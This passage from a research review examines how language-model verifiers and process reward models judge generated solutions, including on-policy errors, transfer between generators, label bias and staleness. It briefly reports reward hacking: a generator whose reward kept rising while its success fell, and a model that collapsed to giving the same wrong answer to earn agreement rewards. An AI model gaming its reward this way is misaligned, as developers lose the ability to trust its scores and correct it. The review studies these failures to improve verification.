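It is less clear which part of the procedure reduces false acceptance. On PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues also tried withdrawing an approval whenever the model's second answer disagreed with the first, but this lowered false acceptance only to 64.9%. Either MirageCheck obtained its rival answers differently, or it withdrew many approvals where the two answers agreed, a case that the published steps don't cover.

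Some of the remaining failures occur even when a model has the information it needs. In another experiment, five of the models judged statements that placed a region's center in the left, right, upper or lower half of an image. When the prompt included the coordinate needed to judge the statement, only 60% of their readable verdicts were right, compared with 55% without it. These small models often failed to draw a simple conclusion from a fact they had been given.

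With MirageCheck as the verifier in the five-round feedback loop, average accuracy stayed at about 41% instead of falling. The share of initially wrong runs in which the verifier approved a wrong answer at least once dropped from 87.7% to 42.7%. The models rejected far more of their errors but rarely improved their answers as a result, as one would expect if they often lacked the knowledge to give a better one.

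In these tests, each model verified only its own answers, so MirageCheck may have reduced the own-error effect, or it may have made the models better at judging anyone's answers.

### Training a model to judge its own solutions

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to every problem in a batch, and a program compared the final answers with an answer key. The researchers discarded malformed solutions and all problems on which the model got every answer wrong, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest. The model judged these, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for verdicts that matched the answer key but not for solving problems.

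After 1,000 steps of training to judge solutions, the smallest model was much more accurate at judging its own. A copy trained to solve the same problems got better at solving them but not at judging solutions. The models trained to judge also solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter.

A practical way to test the verdicts is to use them to help a model choose among its own answers. For the smallest model after self-verification training, adding the verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set of 500 problems and from 25.8% to 27.2% on Olympiad problems. For the copy trained to solve problems, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% on the first set and made almost no difference on the second. Self-verification training therefore seems to have given the model some information about its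 errors that voting alone did not provide, though this raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

Training discards problems when all eight of the model's answers are wrong, which limits what this shows about blind spots. The chance of that is only 0.4% if the model solves a problem half the time, but 43% if it solves it 10% of the time, and a problem it never solves is always discarded. The training therefore concentrates on problems where the model has at least some of the knowledge it needs, and leaves out most of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found so hard to detect. Chen, Wang and colleagues discard these problems because they are usually beyond the model's ability and it learns little from them. That is reasonable for training, but it leaves the hardest part of the question untested, which is whether a model can learn to catch errors it makes consistently.

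They also had the models judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which none of them had seen in training. The table gives the accuracy of the verdicts.

| Verifier | Before training | After training to solve | After training to self-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

What the models learned from their own errors evidently carried over to another model's errors. Compared with training to solve problems, the benefit was large for the smallest model but less than a point for the largest. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training, so the transfer was not between unrelated model families. If most of the DeepSeek solutions were right, a verifier could also have raised its accuracy just by accepting more of them.

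### Training on one generator and judging another

If each generator made its own kinds of error, a verifier should learn much more from the output of the generator it will judge than from another generator's output. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this on coding agents in *SWE-RM*. Their verifier, a Qwen3 model, reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a bug and estimates the probability that it succeeded. They trained it on records from the agent it would judge, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from both, with test results as labels. The table gives the verifier's AUROC for each of the two agents it judged.

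| Source of the training records | Judging Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Judging Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| The agent being judged | 0.785 | 0.727 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.728 |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.751 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so most of what the verifier learned seems to apply to either generator's errors. But AUROC is an average over all the errors, so a small group that only a verifier trained on-policy would catch might not show up in it.

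Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that the source of the errors had a larger effect. They trained an agent to write both a repair and a test to verify it. During training, software and a separate model altered the agent's repairs, and the benchmark's own tests identified which versions were wrong. The agent earned a reward when those versions failed its test.

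After training, the agent's tests rejected 91% of wrong repairs with kinds of alteration seen in training and 84% of those with new kinds. They rejected 79% of alterations by a model not used in training, and 74% of real errors by other systems. A developer who measured only the kinds seen in training would expect the tests to miss 9% of errors, but they might miss 26% in use. The real errors may be subtler than the artificial ones, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of the decline. Training did improve the rejection rate for real errors, which had been 62% before reinforcement learning. The tests also accepted more correct repairs (78%, up from 60%), so they had not just become stricter.

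Mohsin and colleagues then swapped the trained and untrained versions of the generator and verifier. Pairing the untrained generator with the trained verifier raised the share of bugs it fixed from 31.9% to 36.5%. The trained verifier helped both versions of the generator about equally (estimated difference −0.1 percentage points, 95% interval −2.6 to 2.4). So there is no sign that the verifier depended on the generator it was trained with, although both came from the same original model.

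A verifier can also be an ordinary program. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) used GPT-4.1's outputs to develop small Python programs that check answers. It reports that these programs often worked on other models' outputs, improving F1 by up to 54.4 points, but gave no benefit in a few cases.

### Reward models that score each step

Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a solution. Developers use them to choose among solutions and to reward a generator during training. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) labelled each step automatically by having a generator finish the solution from that step 16 times. A step scored higher the more often the generator reached the right answer.

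Their reward models also helped generators that had not produced the training data. When a reward model trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B's solutions chose the best of eight solutions from the stronger OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the score on competition mathematics rose from 66.2% to 70.4%. Choosing from 64 gave no further improvement. In another test, a reward model trained on a weaker Mistral model's solutions helped a DeepSeek model less than it had helped the Mistral model. The researchers suggest that some steps were scored too low because the Mistral model had failed to complete the solution from them, though the DeepSeek model could have.

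*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) expresses this as a sum of two errors. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the generator used for labelling reaches the right answer from a given step, and *q*₂ the chance for the generator now in use. Then

score − *q*₂ = (score − *q*₁) + (*q*₁ − *q*₂).

Suppose the old generator succeeds from a step 20% of the time and the new one 80%. A reward model that has learned the old labels perfectly scores the step 0.2, which is 0.6 too low for the new generator. More training on the same labels can't reduce this error, because all of it comes from the difference between the two generators.

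Even so, such a model can help train a generator from another family. In *HumblePRM* (2026), process reward models built on Qwen 3.5 guided the training of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, whose score on ambiguous images rose from 59.0% to 63.6%. Training with a reward for the final outcome alone lowered the score to 55.4%.

### Labels and staleness

A model's own (on-policy) errors are the best training material in one respect, since they are the mistakes the verifier will face. But someone has to label them, and the model can't reliably do that itself. If a model that wrongly believes 1900 was a leap year labelled its own calculations about that February, it would mark most of them correct, and training on those labels would strengthen the belief.

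*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a similar failure. In one experiment, a model earned a reward when its answer matched the most common answer among 16 solutions. At first this worked about as well as using the true answers, but training collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The paper's main method also uses no answer key. It trains a separate verifier on labels based on agreement about individual steps. A generator trained with that verifier averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% for one trained on the true answers. Agreement can therefore provide useful labels, except when the model repeats the same error across solutions.

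Reliable labels are easiest to get for questions that already have an answer key or a set of tests, but those are also the questions where a developer least needs a language model as verifier. How useful this training is therefore depends on whether it carries over to questions without a key. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

The balance of correct and incorrect labels in the training data also matters. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of mathematical solutions, 73% of the steps are correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that standard training on such data makes verifiers too lenient. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Training on pairs of right and wrong steps instead reduced false acceptance on PRMBench from 69% to 47%. The errors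 in PRMBench are planted, so these figures may not hold for a generator's own mistakes.

A collection of on-policy errors also becomes outdated when the generator changes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a generator against a reward model built from an earlier version's attempts. The reward kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell. Several reward models trained on different parts of the same data all gave rising scores too, so adding more verifiers from that data did not reveal the problem.

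One remedy is to keep training the verifier on new errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to make errors that the reward model misses, while the reward model learns to detect them. This improved solvers' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But errors made to escape detection may differ from those a generator makes while attempting a correct solution. Self-verification training avoids that difference by collecting the current model's own errors at every step, though it requires labelling new solutions for as long as the model keeps changing.
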